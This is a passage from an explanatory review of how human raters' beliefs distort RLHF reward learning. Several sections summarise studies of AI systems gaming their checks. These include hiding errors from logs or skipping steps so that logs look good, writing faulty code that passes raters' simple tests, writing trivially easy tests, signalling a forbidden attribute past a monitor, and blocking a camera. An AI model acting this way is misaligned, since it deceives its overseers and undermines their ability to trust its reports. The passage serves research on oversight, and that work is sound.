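The middle step holds because she values $a_b$ at least as highly as $a_c$. The loss is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$ per decision and $2T\varepsilon$ over $T$ decisions.

This version assumes that raters answer according to the belief-based model and that training accurately recovers their values from those answers. Too few comparisons, or raters who judge in some other way, would cause further losses that the formula doesn't include.

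The limit can also be far above the actual loss. If a rater thinks the car has a 5% chance of falling and the true figure is 1%, she undervalues the cliff road by 4, so the limit on the loss is 8. The car loses only 1, because it takes a road worth 8 instead of one worth 9. A smaller mismatch lowers the limit but doesn't always lower the loss, so the limit is consistent with the odd result at a noise level of 0.1.

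### Judging by the skill the system will have

Raters should therefore judge by what the system will be able to do once it is trained. Their labels should still reflect feasibility, because a rater who ignores it will prefer the cliff road for every car, including cars that will still drive badly when training ends.

The harm depends, as in the library example, on whether failed attempts count against the system during training. Some methods train the policy directly to take the actions that raters approve of. If raters approve of the cliff road because a perfect driver would take it, the car learns to take it, and the labels don't discourage this even if the car can't stay on the road. A developer who uses the labels only to learn how good each outcome is doesn't need raters to be cautious, provided the car practises in a realistic simulator or somebody has measured its success rate. The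 case for leaving feasibility in the label is strongest when nobody has measured the system's skill and the label is the only safeguard against the car taking a road it can't handle.

Raters also can't observe the skill that matters, which is the skill the system will have after training. The model used by Assmus and colleagues assumes that raters expect the behaviour they see to continue. Early in training, a car may swerve, and a rater who expected this to continue would send it the long way round. That is sensible while the car drives badly but may be wrong once it is trained. Her caution may even be partly self-fulfilling, because a car that learns to avoid narrow roads gets little practice at driving on them.

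A developer may be able to predict how much the system will improve better than the rater can, based on earlier systems or tests partway through training. But the forecast can be too high or too low. If the developer tells raters to expect an excellent driver and training falls short, the raters' labels will train a mediocre car to drive along the cliff.

### When a better system inherits the labels

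None of these studies took labels that raters had given for one system and used them to train a more capable one, so the effect has to be inferred. The simulation strongly suggests that it would hurt performance. Raters who assume a noise level of 0.3 when the agent is flawless are in much the same position as raters who accurately judged an older, clumsier agent and whose labels a developer then reuses. In the simulation, that mismatch reduced the return by more than three-quarters.

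As with the librarian's score for plan A, a developer couldn't tell from the old labels which ones the improvement had made wrong. Labels can also be wrong for a less capable system. A developer who reuses comparisons made for a large, capable system to train a smaller one could teach the smaller one to attempt things it can't do.

Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, study a related problem in data that mixes clips from good and bad policies. In their example, a poor policy does better in one situation, scoring 10, and the best policy does better in another, scoring 20. Without a record of which policy produced each clip, the preferences seem to contradict each other, and a standard method attributes the contradiction to chance. Cho and colleagues therefore label each clip with its policy and use the labels in training, which improved results in simulated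 control tasks.

In the cliff road example, a developer would need to record what each rater believed about the car's skill as well as who was driving, because two raters can watch the same car and disagree about how good it is. Recording the system's version, what raters had seen it do, and how likely they thought it was to succeed would let the developer find the labels most likely to be out of date.

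The developer wouldn't have to replace all the comparisons. If two clips demand about the same skill, a better driver is more likely to succeed at both, so the preference between them will often stay the same. The developer would need to collect new comparisons between a safe option and one that was too difficult for the old system.

### Showing raters what the system can do

Dandekar and colleagues advise developers to show raters representative examples of the system's behaviour before they label anything. Their experiment suggests that a short video can be enough to change people's answers, so this is easy to try.

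That also makes it easy to abuse. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish calibration, which gives raters an accurate picture of what the system can do, from manipulation, which pushes them towards the answers somebody wants. The two can look similar in practice. In their study, the safe and unsafe videos gave opposite impressions before the same set of comparisons, so they couldn't both have been representative, yet participants had no way to tell which was misleading. A company that showed raters only its car's best drives would get labels that favour bolder driving, and could describe the video as rater training.

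One safeguard would be to choose the examples at random from recent drives, including the failures, and to state the failure rate as a number. The number matters more than the clips when failures are rare, because most raters won't see one. If a car goes over the edge on 1% of its trips, about 82% of raters who each watch 20 randomly chosen trips will see no failures.

Developers can also try to change how raters judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tests three ways of doing this with a delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Participants always knew the scoring rules, so the aim was to change how they used the rules to compare two paths.

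Showing people the return or regret of each path made their answers fit that measure significantly better. But this requires knowing the reward function, which developers are trying to learn in real training. Teaching people to calculate one of the measures and then letting them judge unaided is more practical, and it also had a significant effect, with ten people in each group. When the researchers taught people in one game and tested them in another, the training carried over for return but not for regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people were tired, because regret is harder to calculate. Untrained people were also already fairly close to judging by regret, which left less room for improvement.

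Changing the question was the easiest method to apply and had the weakest effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers slightly towards return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on how well answers fitted regret. These groups had only nine people each, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

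Better agreement with a model also doesn't guarantee a better system. People trained to judge by return did so reliably, but the reward functions learned from their answers led to worse behaviour than those learned from untrained people's answers. None of the training taught raters to judge by what the vehicle could actually do. The regret measure assumes that the car drives perfectly afterwards, so raters who learned it thoroughly would recommend the cliff road for every car. Asking "Which of these should this car do, given how well it drives?" would be closer to what Dandekar and colleagues recommend, though these experiments didn't include such a question.

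Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting separate sets of answers for different preference models. When raters judge by return, they prefer winning a lottery to losing it. When they judge by regret, they treat buying the ticket as a mistake. A developer can learn from the two sets how good the prize is and that the gamble isn't worth taking, but a single set of mixed answers might hide either fact.

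Telling raters what their answers are for can also change those answers. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people played the ultimatum game differently when an AI system would learn from their play, in order to teach it habits they wanted it to have. A rater of driving clips might likewise choose the cautious clip as a lesson, even if she thinks the car could handle the faster one. Her label would then reflect neither her beliefs about the car nor how good she thinks each drive was. A developer who shows raters the car's record should also tell them whether to give their honest assessment or to teach the car a habit.

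For the library, the equivalent of a driving video would be a random sample of records that the system has repaired, with its mistakes left in. The former librarian could use this sample to revise her estimate that plan A has a 0.3 chance of success, provided she can recognise a wrong record.

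## Answers that raters cannot check

A rater can also doubt finished work. Suppose the system carries out plan A and gets all 60,000 records right. The former librarian checks 100 of them at random and finds no mistakes. If 3% of the records were wrong, such a sample would still contain no mistakes about one time in 20, so she can't rule out 1,800 bad records. She also can't read Hungarian, so she would miss most mistakes in the Hungarian collection. If she thinks the repair has a 60% chance of being sound, and an unsound one is worth nothing to her, she will score a perfect catalogue at 6 instead of 10.

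This doubt is about verifiability rather than feasibility. Telling her the system's success rate would help only if someone else had checked its work.

### A log that leaves something out

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees only part of what a system did. She sees an observation $o$, such as a log file, and gives each thing that could have happened, $s$, a probability $B(s \mid o)$. If $G(s)$ is how good $s$ would really be for her, her score is the average

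$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

She compares logs by putting these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula. Standard RLHF then treats each score as the worth of what the system really did, so the system learns to produce logs that look good to her. (The raters of the self-driving car were unsure what would happen next, whereas this rater is unsure what has already happened.)

In one of their examples, a system has to install Python, a programming language, and then NumPy, an add-on for numerical work. By default, the NumPy installation prints a message only if it fails. If only Python appears in the log, the system may have installed NumPy or never tried. The system can also turn on detailed logging, which proves that the installation worked but fills the log with text the rater would rather not see.

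Installing Python is worth 1 to her and installing NumPy is worth another 5. A failed attempt costs 1, and so does a long log after a successful one. Half of all attempts succeed. When the log mentions only Python, a sceptical rater might think there is a 10% chance that NumPy is there, and score the result at 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5. If the system did install NumPy, the result is really worth 6. These are the averages for each thing the system could do:

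| What the system does | True average | Score from a sceptical rater (10%) | Score from a trusting rater (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs NumPy with the usual settings | 3 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Installs NumPy with detailed logging | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Stops after installing Python | 1 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

Training on the sceptical rater's scores favours detailed logging, which loses 0.5, while training on the trusting rater's scores favours skipping NumPy, which loses 2. Installing NumPy with the usual settings is the best option, but no rater ranks it first, regardless of how much she trusts a silent log. This is because skipping NumPy always produces the same log as a successful installation, without the risk of an error message.

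Lang and colleagues trained a reward model on choices made by simulated raters, not humans. The system learned to use detailed logging when the rater was sceptical and to skip NumPy when the rater was trusting, as these averages predict.

### Overrating bad work and underrating good work

The trusting rater overestimates a system that skipped NumPy, by 5.5 − 1 = 4.5. The sceptical rater underestimates a system that installed it quietly, by 6 − 1.5 = 4.5. Lang and colleagues define the two errors as

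$$E^+ = \max(0,\ \text{score} - G) \qquad\qquad E^- = \max(0,\ G - \text{score})$$

and give a name to the bad behaviour that each one encourages. A system shows "deceptive inflation" if it gets higher scores than the best policy would while increasing the average overestimate. It shows "overjustification" if it reduces the average underestimate but does worse for the rater than the best policy would. They prove that if the same events always produce the same log, and training on the scores leads the system away from the best policy, the system must show at least one of the two.

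Showing good work to a rater is usually helpful, and it counts as overjustification only when it takes too much away from the work itself. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student's weekly hour with an adviser. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the meeting planning. If the student spends the whole hour explaining, the adviser learns more about last week's work, but they make no plans.

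The cost can be much larger than a long log. In another of their examples, the system has installed some graphics drivers, worth 1, and could go on to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on a graphics card. Success would be worth another 10 and failure would cost 5. With only a 10% chance of success, the system should stop. But it could also have tried, failed and suppressed the error message, which would cost 6. Suppose the rater sees a log that ends after the drivers and is 90% sure that the system is hiding a failure. She scores an honest decision to stop at

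$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (1 - 6) = -4.4$$

An open attempt to install CUDA is worth −2.5 on average, and the rater scores it correctly because the log shows what happened. But because she doubts what she can't see, training favours an attempt that will probably fail over a sensible decision to stop.

### What a developer must know about the rater's beliefs

A developer who knew what the rater believed when she saw each log could build those beliefs into the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where standard RLHF had failed. It produced the best policy in three, including both NumPy cases, though they attribute one of the three to luck. In the fourth, the system still learned to hide errors. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the system suppressed error messages, so the developer can infer only the average value of those two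 outcomes from the ratings. A reward function can therefore fit the ratings perfectly while greatly overvaluing success with the messages suppressed and undervaluing success without suppression.

Real raters don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suppose instead that a rater thinks in terms of features, such as whether a program works or contains a security flaw. Write $R_k$ for how much she values feature $k$, $\lambda_k$ for how strongly it is really present, and $\epsilon_k$ for how strongly she believes it is present. Then

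$$\text{score} = \sum_k \epsilon_k R_k \qquad\qquad \text{true worth} = \sum_k \lambda_k R_k$$

To recover the true worth, the developer needs to know which features matter to the rater, what she believed about each item she rated, and which features each item really has. The developer can then work out the values $R_k$ from the rater's scores and apply them to the real features.

This can work even if she makes mistakes. Suppose she gives a program a score of 3 because it works, without noticing its security flaw. If she misses every such flaw, the developer can't learn from her scores how bad she thinks flaws are, and a reward function that rewards them would fit her scores as well as the correct one. But if she notices the flaw in a second, otherwise identical program and gives it −5, the developer can infer that she values such a flaw at −8. The first program should then get −5 too, even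 though she missed its flaw.

Lang and Forré prove that no ambiguity remains if the real features of every possible outcome can be built by adding and subtracting the combinations of features that the rater believed she saw. She doesn't have to recognise a feature every time, but if she never recognises it, we can't learn from her scores what it is worth.

The same reasoning applies to good work that a rater undervalues. The former librarian can recognise an accurate record of an English novel, so her ratings of those records show how much she values accuracy. A developer could give the same credit to accurate Hungarian records, but whoever supplies $\lambda_k$ would have to establish that those records are accurate, because the method recovers only what she values.

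Lang and Forré suggest getting $\lambda_k$ from the internal workings of a very capable AI model, and $\epsilon_k$ from a version of the model that shares the rater's blind spots, such as an earlier, less capable one. They present this as a preliminary idea and haven't tested it. An error in the capable model's judgment would carry over into the reward, and the rater could not catch it.

### How often people reject correct answers

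Most of the evidence on these errors concerns wrong answers that people accept. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge answers a language model gave before and after RLHF. The raters had three minutes for each question about a long passage and ten minutes for each computer program. RLHF hardly changed how often the model was right, but in one version of the question task, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. For programs, it rose by 18.3 percentage points. Raters typically tried two or three simple tests on each program, and the model learned to write faulty programs that passed them. Everyone doing the same task had the same time limit, so the study doesn't show how much a longer limit would have helped.

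In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts rejected 10% of the correct ratings and caught only 44% of the planted errors.

A 10% rate sounds low, but its importance grows as a system improves. If experts made errors at the same rates with other systems, this is what would happen to every 1,000 outputs:

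| Outputs that are correct | Correct outputs rejected | Wrong outputs rejected | Rejections that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 220 | 19% |
| 90% | 90 | 44 | 67% |
| 99% | 99 | 4 | 96% |

If a system is right 90% of the time, a developer who treated every rejection as a sign of bad work would be wrong two times in three. The true share of mistaken rejections could be higher, because a better system's remaining errors may be harder to catch.

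An expert might reject a correct rating because she could not check it, checked it carelessly, or disagreed about what good teaching is. The usual way of scoring raters can hide which reason applied. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a fact-checking study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), 475 people judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, and got 75.1% right on average. They could mark a sentence as "Unsupported", which the researchers counted as "Inaccurate". A person who found no evidence for a true sentence was therefore counted the same way as a person who thought it was false.

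None of these studies isolates the effect of a rater's own inability to check an answer. Researchers could do so by showing raters correct answers, giving a random half of the raters a reliable way to check them, and comparing how often the two groups reject them. Raters would also need the option to say "I can't tell". The underrating of good work that Lang and colleagues describe is well supported as a theory, but its size among real raters will be unknown until someone runs such an experiment.

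### Specialists, critics and search results

The obvious remedy is to hire raters who know the subject. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of about 40,000 comparisons, Wang, Zeng and colleagues required a relevant degree for science questions and software engineering experience for coding questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among these specialists was 0.894 and 0.897, compared with 0.896 among raters of general questions. These figures are weak evidence about whether specialists are better, because the groups rated different questions and the researchers had already removed outlying ratings and the comparisons with the largest disagreements. Reward models trained on the collection scored about 10 percentage points higher on two standard tests than earlier reward models, but the collection was also larger and more varied than its predecessor.

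Specialists can still disagree about facts and miss factual errors. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts judged whether claims in AI news reporting were true, and their agreement was only 0.39, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance. Fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that the experts had accepted and an AI judge had marked as false. In 60% of these cases, the AI judge was right or had found a real ambiguity. The experts had accepted, for example, a claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

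Another remedy is to have an AI model write a critique for the rater to read. Jain and colleagues describe the results so far as promising but mixed. CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find mistakes in code, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Critiques point out faults, so they are better suited to stopping raters from accepting bad work than from rejecting good work. If a critique reported faults that weren't there, raters would be more likely to reject good work.

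Jain and colleagues compared ten forms of help from an AI fact-checker. They used the AI's own judgment when it was confident and asked people about the 280 sentences where it was least sure. On those sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time without help and the AI was right 60.5% of the time. Showing people the AI's verdict and confidence made them rely on it too much. Showing them only search results and quotations worked best:

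| Who judges | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| People alone (majority vote) | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the uncertain cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with search results for the people | 91.3% |

As people improved with practice, the search results stopped helping, and the forms of help that pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports separate results for items the AI got right and items it got wrong, among 122 on which the AI had low confidence. One form of help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the items the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. Another form of help left people 25.1 points less accurate than the first on the items the AI got right, which is about 8 points worse than no help. A developer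 who wants raters to recognise more good work therefore has to test each aid on correct answers as well as wrong ones.

### Rewarding only what an overseer can foresee

These remedies are all meant to help raters credit work that deserves it. But some researchers argue that a system shouldn't get credit for work that nobody can understand, even if some of it is excellent.

Giving credit to plans that a rater can't follow can make more of them harmful, because training then favours any plan that she can't fault. Suppose nine in ten of these plans are good, worth 10 each, and the tenth does hidden damage of 50. The average is 4, so giving them credit seems reasonable. But if training raises the harmful share to three in ten, the average falls to −8. Wen and colleagues found an increase in convincing wrong answers, which suggests that this is a real risk.

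Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that accepts the loss of some good work in order to avoid this. They are worried about reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way that the designers wouldn't want if they understood it. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards expected later, so a system can learn to take a harmless-looking step now that lets it cheat several steps later. MONA (short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) removes the later rewards and replaces them with a forecast:

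$$\text{reward for a step} = r^I + r^A$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step leads to. A system can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

The overseer could ask whether a step would help if she had to finish the task herself. Farquhar and colleagues consider this one of the safest versions and also the most restrictive. It would limit the system to what the former librarian could do herself, and she could never rebuild 60,000 records. She could instead ask whether the step would help if the system continued the task. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, since judging a plan is easier than carrying it out.

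They tested the method on three tasks designed to make cheating possible:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning a reward if the program passed. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. With MONA it earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of proper tests.
- A language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on the loan from its own summary. The researchers had made nationality a perfect guide to the rewarded decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, and a monitor failed to notice. With MONA, it did about as well as possible without using nationality.
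- A simulated agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera with one box and then push both in.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original researchers' data on a version of the camera task. The agent cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training. With MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

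These results are strong evidence that removing later rewards stops this kind of cheating. They are much weaker evidence about human overseers, because automated checks or a formula supplied all the approval. In the loan task, the researchers once accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the results hardly changed, so the approval had little effect there. Heath also replaced the perfect forecasts in the camera task with learned ones. The best version never cheated, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time, probably because he had trained it very briefly.

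### What the safer method gives up

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the drawback of MONA with a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer scoring that move in advance would have given it a low score, so a system trained with MONA would probably never learn to play it. Ordinary training could discover the move safely because Go has exact rules for winning, but few other tasks have a measure of success that is so hard to cheat.

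The method can still produce systems that are better than their overseers. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the method finds the best policy when the forecasts are perfect. If the forecasts assume that an expert will finish the task, the system does at least as well as the expert, because at every step it can pick the action that would leave the expert in the best position. But the system can't learn the value of a plan that the overseer wrongly expects to fail.

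Ordinary training on reliable results would correct that mistake, because the plan would succeed and earn its reward. MONA is designed to block this correction. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decision's outcome, the model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. Telling an overseer how often the system's past plans had worked would improve her forecasts, but it might also bring back some of the cheating, since past results would again affect the reward.

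MONA doesn't protect against cheating that takes only one step. The model in the programming task could still write a program that listed the expected answers to its tests. Training can also reward a system for making each step sound better to the overseer than it is, so the method depends on how well she can judge single steps. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought that systems at the time probably didn't need MONA, and recommended closer monitoring instead. They proposed MONA for much more capable systems, whose cheating people might not be able to detect.

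Whether raters should mark down work they cannot check depends on how much harm a hidden failure would do and whether anyone else could check the work independently. A mistake in a Hungarian catalogue record does little harm, and a librarian in Budapest could find it. But if the system rewrote the library's payment software in a way that no engineer could follow, a low score would be sensible even if the software were excellent.

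If the form lets raters mark work as "can't check", the developer can apply this caution openly instead of leaving it hidden in the rater's preference. For example, the developer can withhold credit for the payment software and send the Hungarian records to Budapest to be checked.

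## Raters' preference for familiar text

A rater who can't check an answer may judge it by how closely it resembles answers she has seen before. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether raters favour familiar text even when they think the alternative is just as correct. They call this tendency typicality bias and attribute some of the sameness in trained language models' answers to it. If someone asks such a model for a joke about coffee five times, it may give the same joke each time.

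The researchers used base models, which are trained to predict text but not trained on raters' preferences, to measure how familiar an answer's text is. A base model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the text before it. An answer's score is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities, and a higher score means more typical text.

### Answers that raters scored as equally correct

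HelpSteer, a public collection of ratings, has separate scores for how correct and how helpful each answer is. Zhang and colleagues found 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same request and had the same correctness score. They then estimated how the chance that answer A has the higher helpfulness score depends on typicality:

$$P(A \text{ more helpful}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\ell_A - \ell_B)}}$$

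Here $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the average log-probabilities per token. If familiarity made no difference, $\alpha$ would be 0. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. By these estimates, an answer that is one standard deviation more typical than the other gets the higher helpfulness score about 59% of the time. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

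In a second check on four preference datasets, five smaller base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability between 52% and 62% of the time. This evidence is weaker because the researchers didn't match the answers on correctness, and GPT-4 rather than people labelled one of the datasets.

### How training magnifies a small preference

*Verbalized Sampling* writes the reward for answer $y$ to request $x$ as

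$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's true worth, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model, and $\epsilon(x)$ is noise that is the same for every answer to the request.

Developers usually don't let a system chase this reward freely. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, so training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

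$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the base model. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from answer A to answer B can't raise the total, and neither can shifting it back. That requires

$$r(A) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} = r(B) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}$$

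Rearranging gives the odds of A over B after training:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \; e^{(r(A) - r(B))/\beta}$$

Now put the formula for the reward into the exponent. The noise cancels, because it is the same for both answers. The typicality terms contribute $(\alpha/\beta)\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(B))$, which multiplies the odds by another power of the starting odds:

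$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right)^{1+\alpha/\beta} e^{(r_{\text{true}}(A) - r_{\text{true}}(B))/\beta}$$

If the two answers are equally good, the last factor is 1 and only the power remains. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 6.7, so starting odds of 2 to 1 become about 100 to 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, they would become about 4.4 to 1.

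In this formula, a less typical answer can still overcome its rival's familiarity if its true worth is sufficiently higher. It would need an advantage of about 0.4 just to keep its starting odds. Raters who ignored familiarity would prefer such an answer 60% of the time, yet training would leave the odds unchanged, as if the two answers had equal worth.

These numbers are only illustrative, because the derivation uses the probability of a whole answer, while the researchers estimated $\alpha$ from averages per token. If the reward really depends on the average, the exponent for two answers of $n$ tokens each is $1 + \alpha/(n\beta)$, and the same starting odds of 2 to 1 change much less:

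| Length of both answers | Exponent | Odds after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 6.7 | 104 to 1 |
| 10 tokens | 1.57 | 3.0 to 1 |
| 100 tokens | 1.06 | 2.1 to 1 |

The effect could still be large for long answers, since they often differ in probability by far more than 2 to 1. An answer whose average typicality is one standard deviation higher would have its odds multiplied by about 33 at $\beta = 0.1$, whatever its length. A mild preference could therefore produce a narrow range of answers, but a developer can't predict from the formula how narrow the range will be.

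### Why raters might prefer typical answers

Zhang and colleagues attribute the preference to human psychology. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and they tend to believe statements that are easy to read. We therefore can't tell from the psychology alone whether a rater who picks the more typical answer likes it more or finds it more believable.

Suppose the former librarian prefers a repair plan that follows the usual cataloguing procedure to an unusual one. She may simply like how it reads. She may find it easier to check because she knows what such a plan should contain, which is a matter of verifiability. Or she may expect the unusual plan to fail, which is a matter of feasibility. Her taste in how a plan reads is neither, so a measured success rate or a better checking tool would do little to change it.

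HelpSteer's ratings can't separate these reasons. Matching the answers on correctness may have hidden some of the distrust, because a rater who doubted an unusual answer may have given it a lower correctness score, which would have excluded the pair from the 6,874 pairs.

Answers with equal correctness scores can also differ in quality. One may be clearer or more complete, and a base model may assign clear writing a higher probability. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers have long assumed that probable text tends to be better because it is more like what people write. It adds that earlier work found a limit to this, near the average unpredictability of human text. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) likewise found that good text tends to be about as surprising as the model's text is on average, not as predictable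 as possible. Some of the 0.57 may therefore be credit for good writing, and the formula's typicality bonus can't be right for the most predictable text because it never stops rising.

It is hard to vary a story's predictability without also changing its quality. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tried to produce pairs of stories that differed only in predictability, either by making a language model's word choices more random or by picking out stories that happened to be less predictable. They then scored eight pairs without knowing which story was which. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or less out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the eight more predictable ones. In one low-scoring story, a map shows a river that disappeared centuries ago, and a character asks why the river is missing from the map. The researchers preferred the more predictable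 story in six pairs, often for good reason. A rater could make the same choices without any preference for familiar text, although eight pairs is a very small sample and the researchers had chosen four of them to be extreme.

In fiction, raters may even prefer less predictable text. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, used 28 language models to measure how predictable passages were, and scored the passages with a separate model trained on experts' writing preferences. Less predictable passages got slightly higher scores, with average rank correlations of 0.07 for human writing and 0.11 for the models' writing. These correlations are tiny, and the scores are a model's predictions rather than experts' own ratings, but the results count against a general human preference for typical text. The HelpSteer estimate may not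 apply to experts, or to requests where people want to be surprised.

To test the explanations on ordinary requests, researchers could see whether the preference shrinks when raters can reliably check both answers, or when they are asked to assume that both are correct. If the preference remained in both cases, taste would be a much more likely explanation.

### Where the variety goes

Zhang and colleagues don't claim that typicality bias is the only cause of sameness. Developers usually train a model to imitate example answers, called supervised fine-tuning, before they train it on preferences. If typicality bias were the main cause, most of the loss of variety should occur during preference training.

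Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested this on Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage. They generated 16 answers to every request across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. These are the average changes, as percentages of the base model's variety:

| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitating examples | Training on preferences | Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Variety left |
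|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

In both versions, most of the loss came before the models were trained on any preferences. The 23-point loss in the Instruct version fits the 2025 account better, but much of the preference data came from AI models. Human taste could explain that loss only if those models had learned it from people.

Other models lose variety at other stages. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which imitation training preserved variety and training on preferences reduced it, as the typicality account predicts. The cause of the loss probably varies with the training data.

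Training also removed some variety that was not worth keeping. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared the variety of all answers with the variety of correct ones. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the drop remained when they counted only correct answers. On one programming test, less than 10% remained, so the training had mostly reduced variety among incorrect answers. The loss is harder to judge for stories. The number of effectively different stories per request fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, but an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

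The typicality account makes its clearest prediction when several answers are equally good, because quality can't then explain a preference for one of them. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested models on requests where every option should have come up equally often, and the models gave the same option more than 94% of the time. The account predicts this pattern, and the study traces it to training after the base model, though not specifically to raters' preferences.

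Trained models can also be too varied. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compared how often two answers from a model matched with how often two answers from people did. A ratio of 2 means the model's answers match twice as often. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models tested had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. But on programming tasks, where the researchers measured similarity instead of exact matches, two of the four models wrote more varied programs than people did. After further training on about 3,000 or more survey answers from people, all four models had median ratios within 10% of 1 on every survey.

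These results show that training doesn't always make models too uniform. They don't test typicality bias directly, because a model can lose variety in training and still be more varied than people. Skobelev and colleagues also point out that collecting more preferences doesn't remove a bias that raters share. They instead trained on examples of what people actually answer.

### Whether model judges acquire the same taste

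Developers now often use language models in place of human raters. If training made these models prefer predictable text, they could pass that preference on to the next system. Nik Khah and Bahreini looked for this preference in two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They had the model from each training stage write stories, then judge 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

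The models' stories became more predictable with training. Their surprisal per token, measured with a base model from the other family, fell by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% for Zephyr. Almost all of this drop occurred while the models were learning to imitate examples, before any training on preferences.

Training hardly changed the models' judgments of which story was better, and no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story exceeded its base model's by as much as one percentage point. With only ten story prompts, a real increase of about 5 points on the most different pairs is still possible. These results limit how far the 2025 account extends to small models judging fiction, but they don't contradict the HelpSteer estimate, which comes from people's ratings of ordinary answers.

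The study also found that one trained judge, when asked which text was "more creative", picked a story with its words scrambled over the original 87% of the time. A developer who asks for creativity to counter typicality bias could therefore get worse labels.

### Getting variety back without new labels

Zhang and colleagues suggest asking for five jokes and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied by an automatic measure. People rated the difference between pairs of jokes at 3.01 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.83 for single requests. Most of that gain came from asking for several jokes at once, which scored 2.93 without probabilities. The probabilities made more difference for poems, which scored 1.90 for single requests, 2.07 for lists and 2.39 for lists with probabilities.

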